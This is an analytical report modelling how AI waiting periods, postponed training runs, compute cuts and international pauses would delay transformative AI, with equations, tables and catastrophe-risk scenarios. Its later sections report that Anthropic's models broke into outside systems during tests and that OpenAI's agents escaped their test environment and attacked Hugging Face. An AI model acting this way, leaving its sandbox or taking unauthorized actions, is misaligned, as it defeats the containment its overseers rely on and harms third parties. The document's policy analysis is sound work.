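A modeller needs to use the same parameters with and without the policy. Suppose the arrival dates have a standard deviation of ten years, and the modeller compares the average of 1,000 runs without the policy to the average of 1,000 different runs with it. Chance alone would typically make the averages differ by about five months, enough to hide a two-month delay. If the modeller instead pairs runs that share the same parameters, and the delays have a standard deviation of two months, the error in the average delay is only about two days.

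Those two days include only the error from doing a limited number of runs, not any error in the model. Pairing removes mistakes that move both dates equally. For example, if the modeller is wrong about how long a time horizon AI needs before it can automate coding, both dates will be wrong by about the same amount and the difference will hardly change. But if the modeller is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, the estimated effect of a waiting period will be wrong too, because a waiting period takes away that speedup.

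When the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its median date for full automation of coding moved roughly three to five years later, mostly because the project had corrected how it modelled AI's contribution to AI research. The two models would presumably also give different estimates of a waiting period's effect.

Only some of the new model's parameters come from data, and the project describes the rest as intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo also wrote that he trusted the model less on how fast takeoff would go than on when it would begin. That matters because a waiting period has most of its effect during takeoff.

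### Why nobody can check the answer afterwards

Once a waiting period is law, we can observe only the arrival date with it, and that date is weak evidence of how much delay the law caused. As a rough illustration, suppose someone thinks the law is equally likely to cause a four-month delay or none. Without the law, they expect the milestone in mid-2030, with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is two years. If the milestone arrives in mid-2032, they should raise their probability that the law caused a delay from 50% to only about 54%, because almost all the other possible causes would explain a two-year surprise better than a four-month effect does.

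Medical researchers can measure a drug's effect by giving it to some patients and not others. Nobody can measure a law's effect on frontier AI development this way, because there is only one frontier and we can't repeat its history without the law.

Researchers could test some of the inputs to these models by experiment. A company could randomly assign some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, and measure how much faster the first group worked. This would help estimate how much a short waiting period slows research, at least at current levels of capability. It would not show how the delays add up over several generations of AI, or how large they become once AI does most of the research.

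### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a set time during which a company may not use a new model to develop more capable ones. Amodei's outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes one, to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. It would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

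Lifland published median estimates for both on 1 December 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared:

| Waiting period | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI is longer than a single waiting period because the company has to wait again after each new model. But each wait adds less than its full length to the delay, since the company keeps working with its older model in the meantime.

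Suppose, for example, that each new model takes as much work as human researchers could do in twelve months without AI. Model A doubles the speed of research, model B triples it, model C makes it six times as fast and model D twelve times. Model B finishes training in month 0, and the waiting period is two months.

| Model finished | No waiting period | Two-month waiting period | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
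| C | month 4 | month 4.7 | 0.7 months |
| D | month 6 | month 7.7 | 1.7 months |
| E | month 7 | month 9.7 | 2.7 months |

Without the rule, researchers start using B immediately and finish C in four months. With the rule, they use A for the first two months and get through four of the twelve months' work. They then switch to B and finish the remaining eight in 2.7 months, so C is 0.7 months late. In general, if the old model lets research run at speed $v_{\text{old}}$ and the new one at speed $v_{\text{new}}$, a waiting period of length $L$ costs

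$$L\left(1-\frac{v_{\text{old}}}{v_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

provided the company doesn't finish the next model before the period ends. If a new model speeds up research by only 10% more than the old one, a 60-day wait costs about five days. If it doubles the speed, the same wait costs 30 days.

People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should therefore expect the rule to have little effect. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project counted this as a political advantage, since these doubters have less reason to oppose the rule.

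If models improve in many small steps, the costs of all the waits add up to approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx L\,\ln\frac{v_1}{v_0}$$

where $v_0$ is the speed at which AI lets research run when the rule begins, and $v_1$ is that speed when AI reaches the milestone. On this approximation, Lifland's estimates for the 14-day period correspond to AI making research about 2.7 times as fast at the Superhuman AI Researcher as at the start, and about 7.4 times as fast at Top-Expert-Dominating AI. His model has many more parts than this, so these figures are only a rough translation of his results. But they show what someone who disagrees with his estimates would have to dispute.

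The approximation overstates the delay when AI improves a lot within one waiting period, because by then the rule has already slowed the improvement that the company is missing out on. Lifland's figures fit this pattern. Scaling up the 14-day estimate proportionally would put the delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI at about four months for a 60-day period and about six for a 90-day one, but he estimates 3.5 to 5 months for periods of 60 to 90 days.

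Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days. This is slightly longer than Lifland's estimates, as one would expect for a later milestone.

In his first essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Lifland estimates that waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about 1.7 times their length. At that ratio, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of about seven months, and probably longer because the effect diminishes as the period lengthens. Lifland recommends a longer period than Amodei's, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested perhaps nine months.

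#### The assumptions behind the estimates

Lifland calls his assumptions for the 60–90 day rule generous. One is that it starts in January 2027, barely a month after Amodei proposed it. A later start would lose the delay that would otherwise have built up by then. That loss would be small if AI is still speeding up research only gradually in 2027, but it could be most of the delay if takeoff begins that year.

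He also assumes that the rule applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in steps too small to count. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

Enforcement is another difficulty, because auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it was helping with AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some practice, but exceptions for safety research would make it harder. A company might describe work as safety research even though it also made the next model more capable. If auditors missed much of this, the true delay would be shorter than the estimate.

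Lifland's figures are only for the initial length of the waiting period, which Amodei's proposal would let an agency increase substantially. The 14-day estimates assume that the company keeps the rule throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has so far committed to it only as an experiment. If Anthropic dropped the rule before AI automated coding, it would miss the period when waiting has the largest effect.

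The estimates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI are less reliable than those for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The AI Futures Project's model mainly tracks AI's ability to do AI research, and the project describes its conversion of this into more general abilities as very rough. Placing the milestone too early or too late would change the estimated delay, because the speed of research changes quickly during takeoff. If the speed were nearly constant around that point, the dates with and without the rule would move together and the estimated delay would barely change.

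### Postponing one training run by six weeks

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the modelling slightly underestimates the effect.

Two to three days is about 5–7% of six weeks. The delay is so short mainly because research continues while the run waits. Researchers can still look for better algorithms, prepare data and train existing models further, and the chips meant for the new run can do some of this work.

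A second invented example shows how better algorithms can shorten the six-week delay. Suppose the run would have taken 120 days and that algorithms are improving 3.5-fold a year, the rate that Whitfill and colleagues calculated. In six weeks, training becomes about 15% more efficient. If the company uses the better algorithms and stops once the model is as capable as originally planned, the run takes about 104 days. The model is then 26 days late instead of 42.

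Those 26 days delay later models only to the extent that the new model would have sped up research during that time. If research would have been 10% faster with the new model than with the old one, the company loses a little over two days of progress, by the same formula as for a waiting period. This is close to Lifland's estimate only because of the numbers chosen for the example. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 13 days.

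The length of the delay also depends on the milestone. If the postponed model were the first with some dangerous capability, that capability would arrive 26 days late in the example, however little the model helped with research. A simulation in which AI improves smoothly can't represent this well, because it spreads new capabilities evenly over time. Real models arrive months apart, so postponing one training run might delay a given capability by weeks or by almost nothing, depending on whether that model is the first to have it.

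The length of the delay also depends on how much research continues. Lifland assumes that Anthropic hasn't stopped its other research, but Mynavi News describes what continues as small-scale internal research and development. If Anthropic cut back its larger experiments too, algorithms would improve more slowly during the six weeks and the delay would be longer. It would also be longer if Anthropic decided in January that its safety measures weren't ready and postponed the run again.

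Lifland considers the six-week postponement less important than a 14-day waiting period kept up throughout takeoff. The postponement happens once, when a new model may be only a somewhat better researcher than the old one, while the waiting period would apply to every model, including those that come when AI does nearly all of the research.

A stricter pause would prevent more of the catching up. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the government could require companies to spend all their compute on running existing models for customers, which would leave none for training or experiments. Even then, companies might generate training data before the pause and save it for later, and human researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to run the models. So a three-month pause of this kind would probably delay transformative AI by somewhat less than three months, but by much more than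 postponing one training run for three months would.

### Cutting research compute tenfold

Waiting periods and postponed training runs let a company keep using all its chips, but a government could instead require it to use far fewer for research. The AI Futures Project's model gives a slowdown factor of about 6 for a tenfold cut in compute, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The cut applies equally to compute for experiments, running AI researchers and training new models.

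A modeller has to decide whether such a cut also applies to compute the company has already used. Many models, including earlier versions of this one, measure capability by multiplying all the compute a company has ever used for training by the efficiency of its current software. Dividing that compute by ten makes the company's best AI much less capable overnight, which is wrong because the company still has the model it trained before the cut. If the modeller leaves the past compute unchanged, every new algorithm in effect improves training runs that ended years ago, and the modelled cut slows progress by at most about half, which is too little.

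The calculation avoids both errors by applying better software only to compute that the company uses from then on:

$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=HS$$

Here $Q$ is the company's accumulated effective compute, which represents the capability of its best AI. $H$ is the compute it uses for training per year, and $S$ is the efficiency of its software. The rate of progress is the percentage growth rate of $Q$, which is $HS/Q$.

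A tenfold cut divides $H$ by ten, so progress immediately becomes ten times slower. Progress then partly recovers because software keeps improving while $Q$ grows very slowly, which raises $HS/Q$ until $Q$ and $S$ grow at the same rate. A cut lasting only a few months would end before much of this recovery, so its slowdown factor would be closer to 10 than to the long-run figure.

To find the long-run slowdown factor, $N$, compare a company whose compute has been cut by a factor of $c$ with an otherwise identical company whose compute has not, at the moment when each reaches the same capability $Q$. Progress at the restricted company is $N$ times slower. Since the rate of progress is $HS/Q$ and $Q$ is the same for both,

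$$N=c\,\frac{S_{\text{full}}}{S_{\text{cut}}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{S_{\text{cut}}}{S_{\text{full}}}=\frac{c}{N}$$

The restricted company has better software at that point, because it needed better software to reach the same capability with less computing.

The growth rate of software efficiency is research effort divided by $S^b$, where $b$, like $\beta$ in Whitfill and colleagues' equation, determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. The cut reduces research effort by a factor of $r$. The restricted company is also looking for harder ideas, since it has already found more of the easy ones, and this slows it by a further factor of $(S_{\text{cut}}/S_{\text{full}})^b$. In the long run, progress is as fast as the growth of software efficiency in both companies, so

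$$N=r\left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^b, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N=\left(r\,c^{\,b}\right)^{1/(1+b)}$$

The formula gives sensible answers at both extremes. If ideas never get harder to find, $b$ is 0 and $N$ equals $r$, so progress slows only as much as research effort falls. If ideas get harder to find extremely quickly, $b$ is very large and $N$ approaches $c$. The restricted company can then hardly improve its software, so it can't make up for the lost computing and progress slows by the full factor of ten.

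For a case in between, take $c=10$, $r=2.5$ and $b=1$. Then $r\,c^b$ is 25, and $N$ is its square root, 5. At any given capability, the restricted company's software is $10/5=2$ times as efficient. The company has 2.5 times less research effort and its next ideas are twice as hard to find, so it progresses five times more slowly.

#### Where the uncertainty comes from

The slowdown factor depends only moderately on when the cut happens. With the AI Futures Project's median parameters, it ranges from 5.2 to about 6 for cuts at different capability levels during takeoff. For a cut two years before the Automated Coder, the median across many parameter sets is about 5.

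Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress, which helps to determine $b$, a parameter nobody can measure directly. Suppose research effort has been doubling every year and $r$ is still 2.5. If software efficiency has also been doubling, $b$ is 1 and a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of 5. If efficiency has been quadrupling, ideas must be getting harder to find at a slower rate, so $b$ is 0.5 and the slowdown factor is 4. If efficiency has grown only 1.4-fold a year, $b$ is 2 and the factor is 6.3. Whitfill and colleagues' interval for the rate of algorithmic progress is very wide, so estimates of $b$ can differ widely too.

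The other important input is $r$, which depends on how much research effort falls when there is less compute for experiments. The AI Futures Project estimated this drop by polling AI researchers. If research effort fell fourfold instead of 2.5-fold, the slowdown factor in the worked example would be 6.3. If it fell only 1.6-fold, the factor would be 4.

Researchers who have always had growing amounts of compute may struggle to judge how well they would manage with a tenth as much. The formula also assumes that each halving of compute reduces research effort by the same proportion. That may hold during takeoff but is less certain today, when human researchers still do much of the work and might find ways to get by with fewer experiments.

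The model probably understates the slowdown in one respect. It treats all of a company's training as a single endless run, so the company can always build on what it has already trained. But some improvements require starting from scratch, which would take the restricted company much longer.

#### From a slowdown factor to a delay

The factor of 6 is the slowdown relative to a freeze, in which the company keeps its existing compute but adds no more. The slowdown is greater relative to compute that keeps growing. If a company with frozen compute would take two years to get from one milestone to the next, it would take about twelve years with a tenfold cut that lasts throughout. The cut therefore adds about ten years to whatever delay the freeze causes. The 80% interval for the slowdown factor puts the added delay between five and fourteen years.

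A 60- or 90-day waiting period could not come close to causing a delay of that size. On these estimates, a real policy aiming for the ten-year delay in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would need to restrict compute severely, or restrict research just as drastically.

Some proposals for American law come close to a tenfold cut in compute. One option in *How to pace the US frontier* would make companies use at least 70% of their compute for serving customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the total is equivalent to 10%.

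Whether that is a tenfold cut depends on the share of compute a company used before. If it had used 60% of its compute to make AI more capable, the cut would be sixfold. With $b$ at 1 and research effort responding to compute as in the worked example, $r$ would be about 2 and the slowdown factor about 3.5. The true factor would probably be lower, because the rule limits a share of compute instead of an amount. A company could keep buying chips and use 5% of them for research, so it would have more research compute by the time it reached a given milestone than if its compute had been cut and then frozen.

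## Models with rivals: how much of a pause is lost to catching up

The simulations described so far follow a single developer. If there are rivals and the stock of chips is growing, a pause can delay AI by less than its own length. A rival that keeps working may reach the next milestone first. The paused developer may also resume with more compute than it had when it stopped, and make up some of the lost time.

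### Pausing for no longer than the lead

*Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of a 2023 debate, describes several proposals, including a "surgical pause" that would use nearly all of a leader's lead. The pause should start just before AI becomes dangerous, because alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, and end just before the rival catches up. If the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the pause should last "1.9999 years".

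A leading company could use its lead to pause without a law or a treaty. Astral Codex Ten raises the objection that nobody may know how large the lead is or when AI is about to become dangerous. Supporters reply that the leader should be very cautious about both, but caution about the size of the lead shortens the pause. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months. A leader that wanted to be sure of staying ahead would therefore have to stop for less than four months, even if it could safely have stopped for nearly eight.

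### Why a follower may need longer than its lag

That calculation assumes the follower doesn't slow down when it has less to copy. The AI Futures Project guesses that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped completely.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) built a model around these judgments. The leader starts at the Automated Coder and, at full speed, reaches Top-Expert-Dominating AI 18 months later. The follower is six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to the follower.

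In the simplest version, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount $a$ of the capability gap $G$ each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share $\delta$ of whatever gap is left. Once the leader stops,

$$\frac{dG}{dt}=-a-\delta G$$

and a gap that starts at $G_0$ disappears after

$$T^*=\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months. The fraction $\delta G_0/a$ compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If there is no diffusion, a follower six months behind catches up in six months. If diffusion supplies about 80% of its progress, it needs twelve.

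In the full model, which adds growing compute and AI that speeds up research, the leader can pause alone for at most 12.0 months before the follower overtakes it. Gan chose the follower's parameters to produce a catch-up time of twelve months, so this figure is not independent evidence for that guess. The model does show what the follower must be like for the guess to be right. Diffusion must supply 81% of its initial progress, and its own research must be as slow as the leader's would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute.

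A follower that depends less on copying catches up sooner. Gan kept the lag at six months and varied the share of the follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion:

| Share of progress from diffusion | Time to catch a leader that has stopped |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months |
| None | 6.0 months |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months |

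The last figure is shorter than the six-month lag because compute has grown since the leader made the same progress. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but thinks China mostly does its own research should therefore expect a safe pause of about half a year.

The leader can lengthen the pause by protecting its methods. If the follower's own research stays the same and the rate of diffusion halves, the longest pause rises from 12.0 to 15.2 months. If the follower's own research slows by a quarter instead, the longest pause rises to 13.5 months.

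The model also leaves out any reaction to the pause. Nora Belrose, whose argument against a pause is quoted in Astral Codex Ten, expects governments that don't join to invest more while they have the chance. She also expects the least cautious researchers to start working for laboratories in those countries, perhaps remotely. Both would speed up the follower's own research and shorten the time the leader has.

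### Losing the lead without losing the delay

The 12.0 months are how long the leader can stop and remain ahead, not how late a given milestone will be. In Gan's model, a follower that overtakes has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the pace the leader would manage at the same capability. If the leader stops for 36 months, the follower passes it after 12, but the leader still reaches Top-Expert-Dominating AI first, in month 39.6 instead of month 18, a delay of nearly 22 months. A milestone only slightly beyond the leader's starting point arrives about 12 months late, because the follower gets there first.

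A leader that pauses can delay the next milestone by at most the length of its lead. The same limit applies to later milestones if the follower can keep up its speed without copying the leader, but otherwise it may not.

A leader can also slow down instead of stopping. It stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research would, which in the model means putting 0.85% of its compute into capability research instead of 50%. It then finishes in month 46.9, about 29 months late, just as the follower catches up. This is a long delay for a country acting alone, but it leaves the leader no margin for error and depends on the follower being as weak as the twelve-month guess implies.

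### Pauses that both countries join

If both countries stop, neither can overtake the other, and the pause can last longer than twelve months. Gan puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe anywhere in the world at 80% if both countries race, 7% if both pause for 24 months, and 2.3% if both pause for 36 months. These figures don't measure how long a pause would delay AI or how likely an agreement is to last.

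The low figures depend on Gan's assumption that the danger from both countries' AI ends when either country reaches Top-Expert-Dominating AI, for example because the winner uses it for defence. If the follower instead continues to the same milestone and its AI remains dangerous until then, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe instead of 7%. The results also depend on the model's starting point, the AI Futures Project's judgment that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan presents the results as a scenario, not as estimates.

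In the same model, a longer delay does not necessarily reduce risk by much. If the leader alone pauses for twelve months and moves its research compute into safety work, the chance of catastrophe is 29%. If it instead slows down for the whole takeoff and finishes 29 months late, the chance is 72%, or 67% if it also puts five times the usual share of its compute into safety. The longer slowdown gives the follower, which takes fewer precautions, many more months with dangerous AI.

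A mutual pause achieves its intended delay only if it lasts, and growing compute makes it harder to maintain. The capability gap stays the same while both sides comply, but each month they have more chips with which they could secretly restart. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs twelve months to reach the leader's level. If it cheats after a year of compliance, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice cheating and respond.

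Gan uses a game between the two countries to work out when this would end an agreement. In the main example, keeping to the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating without being caught is worth 3.2, and a race, which is what follows if the other side catches the cheat in time, is worth 1.0. If $p$ is the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay when

$$3.2(1-p)+1.0p \le 2.5$$

so $p$ must be at least 32%. Inspectors have twelve months to reach that chance at the start of the pause but less than six after two years, which means they must work about twice as intensively. The cost of monitoring rises from 0.86 to 1.80 per country, while each country gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing. The cost overtakes the gain in month 18.9, and from then on neither country would pay it voluntarily.

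That date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering a breach, the date falls to month 10.9. Gan says that the values placed on survival and strategic control aren't based on evidence, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The shrinking response time is a more robust result, because it follows from the growth of compute alone. Unless monitoring gets cheaper or the two countries stop adding chips, the shrinking response time is a problem for the five-year mutual pause in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*.

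### Resuming with more compute

A compute overhang is compute that builds up unused during a pause and allows faster progress afterwards. It can shorten the delay even when there are no rivals. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. When developers resume, they might immediately catch up to where they would have been without the pause, so that it causes no lasting delay. Or progress might restart at its old rate, so that every later milestone is late by the full length of the pause.

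The truth is probably somewhere between the two, but AI Impacts doesn't claim to know where. It would help to know how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, compute matters most and a paused developer could jump straight to the curve. If it would have been far worse, the research done in the meantime was essential and a developer can't skip it.

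How much of a pause a company later makes up also determines how much of its lead it loses by pausing alone. If it quickly returns to the path it was on, it loses little of its lead but causes little delay, while if it restarts at its old rate, it causes the full delay but gives its rivals all that time to catch up. Opponents of a unilateral pause therefore can't fully maintain both that it would cause little delay and that the company would lose its lead.

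Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, worked out an intermediate case. Compute doubles every six months whether or not the company is doing research, and four times as much research compute makes research twice as fast. At any given capability, research is therefore twice as fast if it happens a year later. Suppose a pause of $L$ months begins in month $z$. A later milestone that was due in month $t$ then arrives in month $t_p$, where

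$$2^{t_p/12}=2^{t/12}+2^{z/12}\left(2^{L/12}-1\right)$$

The last term is the research the company missed during the pause. The company has to do that research later, but it has more compute by then, so the research takes less time than the company lost.

Gan calculated that a twelve-month pause at the start of takeoff delays Top-Expert-Dominating AI by only 5.2 months. The same equation gives the delays for other milestones and longer pauses, all starting in month 0:

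| Length of pause | Milestone due in month 6 | Milestone due in month 12 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, due in month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9.3 months late | 7.0 months late | 5.2 months late |
| 24 months | 19.7 months late | 15.9 months late | 12.5 months late |
| 36 months | 30.9 months late | 26.0 months late | 21.6 months late |

By the end of takeoff, the company has made up more than half of the twelve-month pause. If takeoff would have taken 36 months instead of 18, the milestone would be only two months late.

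The company doesn't have to use the extra compute this way. At full speed it would have put half of its compute into capability research. A year later it has four times as much compute, so one eighth of it equals half of the original amount. The company can follow its original path exactly a year late with that eighth, and use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. A regulator who wanted a twelve-month pause to cause a twelve-month delay could limit capability research to one eighth of the company's compute after the pause. In the model with a rival, this is also far more than the 0.85% the leader needs to stay ahead.

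### Early pauses and late ones

A late pause leaves the company less time to use its extra compute before the end of takeoff. By the same equation, a twelve-month pause that begins in month 12 delays Top-Expert-Dominating AI by 9.3 months, compared with 5.2 months for a pause at the start. Someone who wanted to delay that milestone as long as possible would pause late, as in the surgical pause.

Minimising risk can require the opposite. Gan first considers a pause during which safety research achieves nothing, so the pause affects risk only by changing how long the world spends with each level of AI. Gan divides the risk into two parts. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model, and its total depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast.

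A pause adds twelve months of state hazard from the existing model. The company's extra compute then takes it through the later, more dangerous levels faster, so it spends less time at each. For a pause at the start, the waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and the faster progress removes 0.201, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. A later pause removes about as much hazard through faster progress, but the model in use during the wait is more dangerous. The two effects are equal for a pause that begins in month 12.8, and any later pause increases the risk.

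This break-even point concerns risk, not whether the pause causes a delay. It assumes that the danger per month is proportional to speed, so training twice as fast doubles the monthly danger but halves the number of months. If going faster also makes each step more dangerous, the rapid progress after an early pause could increase the risk. The break-even point also depends on the length of takeoff, and moves to month 30 if takeoff lasts 36 months.

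If safety research does work, an early pause looks better still. Gan modelled a twelve-month pause in which the company moves its research compute into safety work and then follows its original path a year late. In the model, pausing at the start of takeoff cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. That holds even if safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, although such a rise in productivity is the main reason for a surgical pause. Waiting helps noticeably only if, in addition, half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful for the most capable models. The best start is then month 9.2, which lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. All these figures depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

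Timing a late pause would also be hard. In this scenario, capability reaches the halfway point in month 15.1 and the end in month 18. A leader that mistimed the pause by three months could miss most of the dangerous period.

Rivals strengthen the case against late delays. In the model with a follower, Gan tested a rule that makes the leader use AI from 21 months earlier for its research, which resembles a very long waiting period. The rule slows the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. It raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 87%, although it would lower the risk if the leader had no rival. The AI Futures Project's preference for late delays therefore depends on how far behind the rival is and how careful it would be.

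### Whether overhang makes pauses backfire

Some opponents of pauses argue that overhang not only shortens the delay but also makes the progress that follows more sudden. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the argument, developers who progress gradually can find and fix problems in fairly simple systems. A pause in training does little to slow improvements in hardware, so when it ends, progress that would have been gradual comes in one jump. Belrose adds that political pressure to lift the pause grows as other countries catch up, which makes a gradual restart unlikely. Matthew Barnett worries that an indefinite pause might collapse after a large overhang has built up.

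The size of the jump would depend on the length of the pause. In Gan's model, the second half of the capability range normally takes 2.9 months. After a twelve-month pause at the start, it takes 2.1 months, which is hardly a sudden leap. After a 36-month pause, it takes less than one month. The objection is much more serious for long pauses than for short ones, unless the company's research compute is also limited after the restart.

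But the objection applies to pauses in training while chip-building continues. If companies add no chips during the pause, they resume with the same compute and progress at the old pace, so in this model every later milestone is delayed by the full length of the pause. If a partial limit on chips let compute double instead of quadruple during the twelve-month pause, Top-Expert-Dominating AI would be 8.4 months late instead of 5.2. Halting chip-building would also stop the decline in response time that threatens a mutual pause.

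Stopping the growth of compute might not entirely prevent catching up, because researchers could save up better algorithms and use them all at once when the pause ends. Gan's equations don't include this effect, so they may overstate the delay from a pause that covers chips as well as training.

They also assume that compute grows at a fixed rate, whatever the rules on training. In practice, a company that can't train new models might buy fewer chips, which would reduce the overhang without any law on chip-building. A company that expects the pause to be short might keep buying chips to be ready when it ends.

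## Pauses by AI companies and the 2023 pause letter

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their work for safety reasons, so there are a few real pauses to compare with the simulated ones. To estimate the delay from a pause, we need to know what the company stopped, for how long, and what it kept doing. We also need to know when the company would otherwise have finished its next model. Companies usually announce what they stopped, but they rarely publish that date.

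### Anthropic's postponed training run

Before Amodei wrote about the postponement, Anthropic disclosed in the IPO prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the company wanted to protect its model weights from theft. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.) Anthropic also warned that training delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

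On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei said that pretraining would start in January 2027 instead of November 2026 and that Anthropic would use the time to improve alignment as well as security. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that no particular incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Six weeks is therefore a minimum, and the stated months allow a delay of up to thirteen weeks, from the first day of November to the last day of January.

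Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports a footnote in which Amodei wrote that continuing smaller-scale work would recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. If it recovered a third of a six-week pause, the new model would be four weeks late.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", while Lifland's model puts its effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at two to three days. Both could be right, because Amodei was comparing the delay with the gaps between developers. He wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and between 12% and 23% of the lead over China. A company could lose that much of its lead with little effect on when someone builds transformative AI.

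#### Whether the run was really due in November

Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the AI industry, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Some people accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the failure as restraint, as in a post reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If chips or data would not have been ready until January anyway, the decision to postpone caused no delay.

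The prospectus is some evidence against this accusation, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic also disclosed the delay before November began, so it didn't invent the explanation after missing the date. But a company can truthfully say it chose to delay a run even if the original date was optimistic.

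Earlier decisions also make the baseline harder to estimate. After its models broke into outside computer systems during tests, Anthropic paused some of its training environments over the summer to add monitoring and strengthen their isolation. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and gave pretraining researchers security work. If these decisions had already put the November run behind schedule, they caused some of the delay that Amodei attributed to the later decision.

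It is also unclear how much of the postponement to credit to Amodei's policy of pacing. Anthropic had promised to stop training at a capability threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't pace the frontier on its own. A company that took this view might still postpone a run to protect its weights, because a theft would hurt its business. Better security could also slow rivals who would otherwise have stolen the model, an effect that doesn't appear in Anthropic's schedule.

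The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the essay is weak evidence about what the delay cost. Tech Trenches inferred from the morning's rise that investors didn't see six weeks as a cost. But investors had known since October about a delay of more than a month, so the price should already have allowed for most of it. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

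Anthropic kept releasing products, according to the same blog, with new models on 22 September and 9 November. These releases don't show that the postponement was trivial either, because the models had finished pretraining long before and a run that starts late in January affects releases several months later.

#### The 14-day rule

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is another voluntary restriction. It applies to research meant to make future models more capable, but not to alignment, security or safety work.

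Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, and that Amodei promised neither an outside check nor a published log of how staff use the model. Without a log, outsiders can't tell whether the waiting period lasted 14 days in practice or had so many exceptions that it changed little.

The rule could nevertheless produce better evidence than the postponed training run, because it applies to every new frontier model. Anthropic could compare how quickly its researchers work in the two weeks before and the two weeks after they may use each model. The difference would help to estimate $v_{\text{old}}/v_{\text{new}}$, the ratio that determines how much delay a waiting period causes. The estimate would be rough, because researchers need time to learn how to use a new model and might save suitable tasks until the restriction ends.

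### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Over the next three months, the company paused several kinds of work, mostly reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What outsiders would need to know |
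|---|---|---|
| RL on its latest models intended for release | two weeks, over by 18 August | how much research continued on other models |
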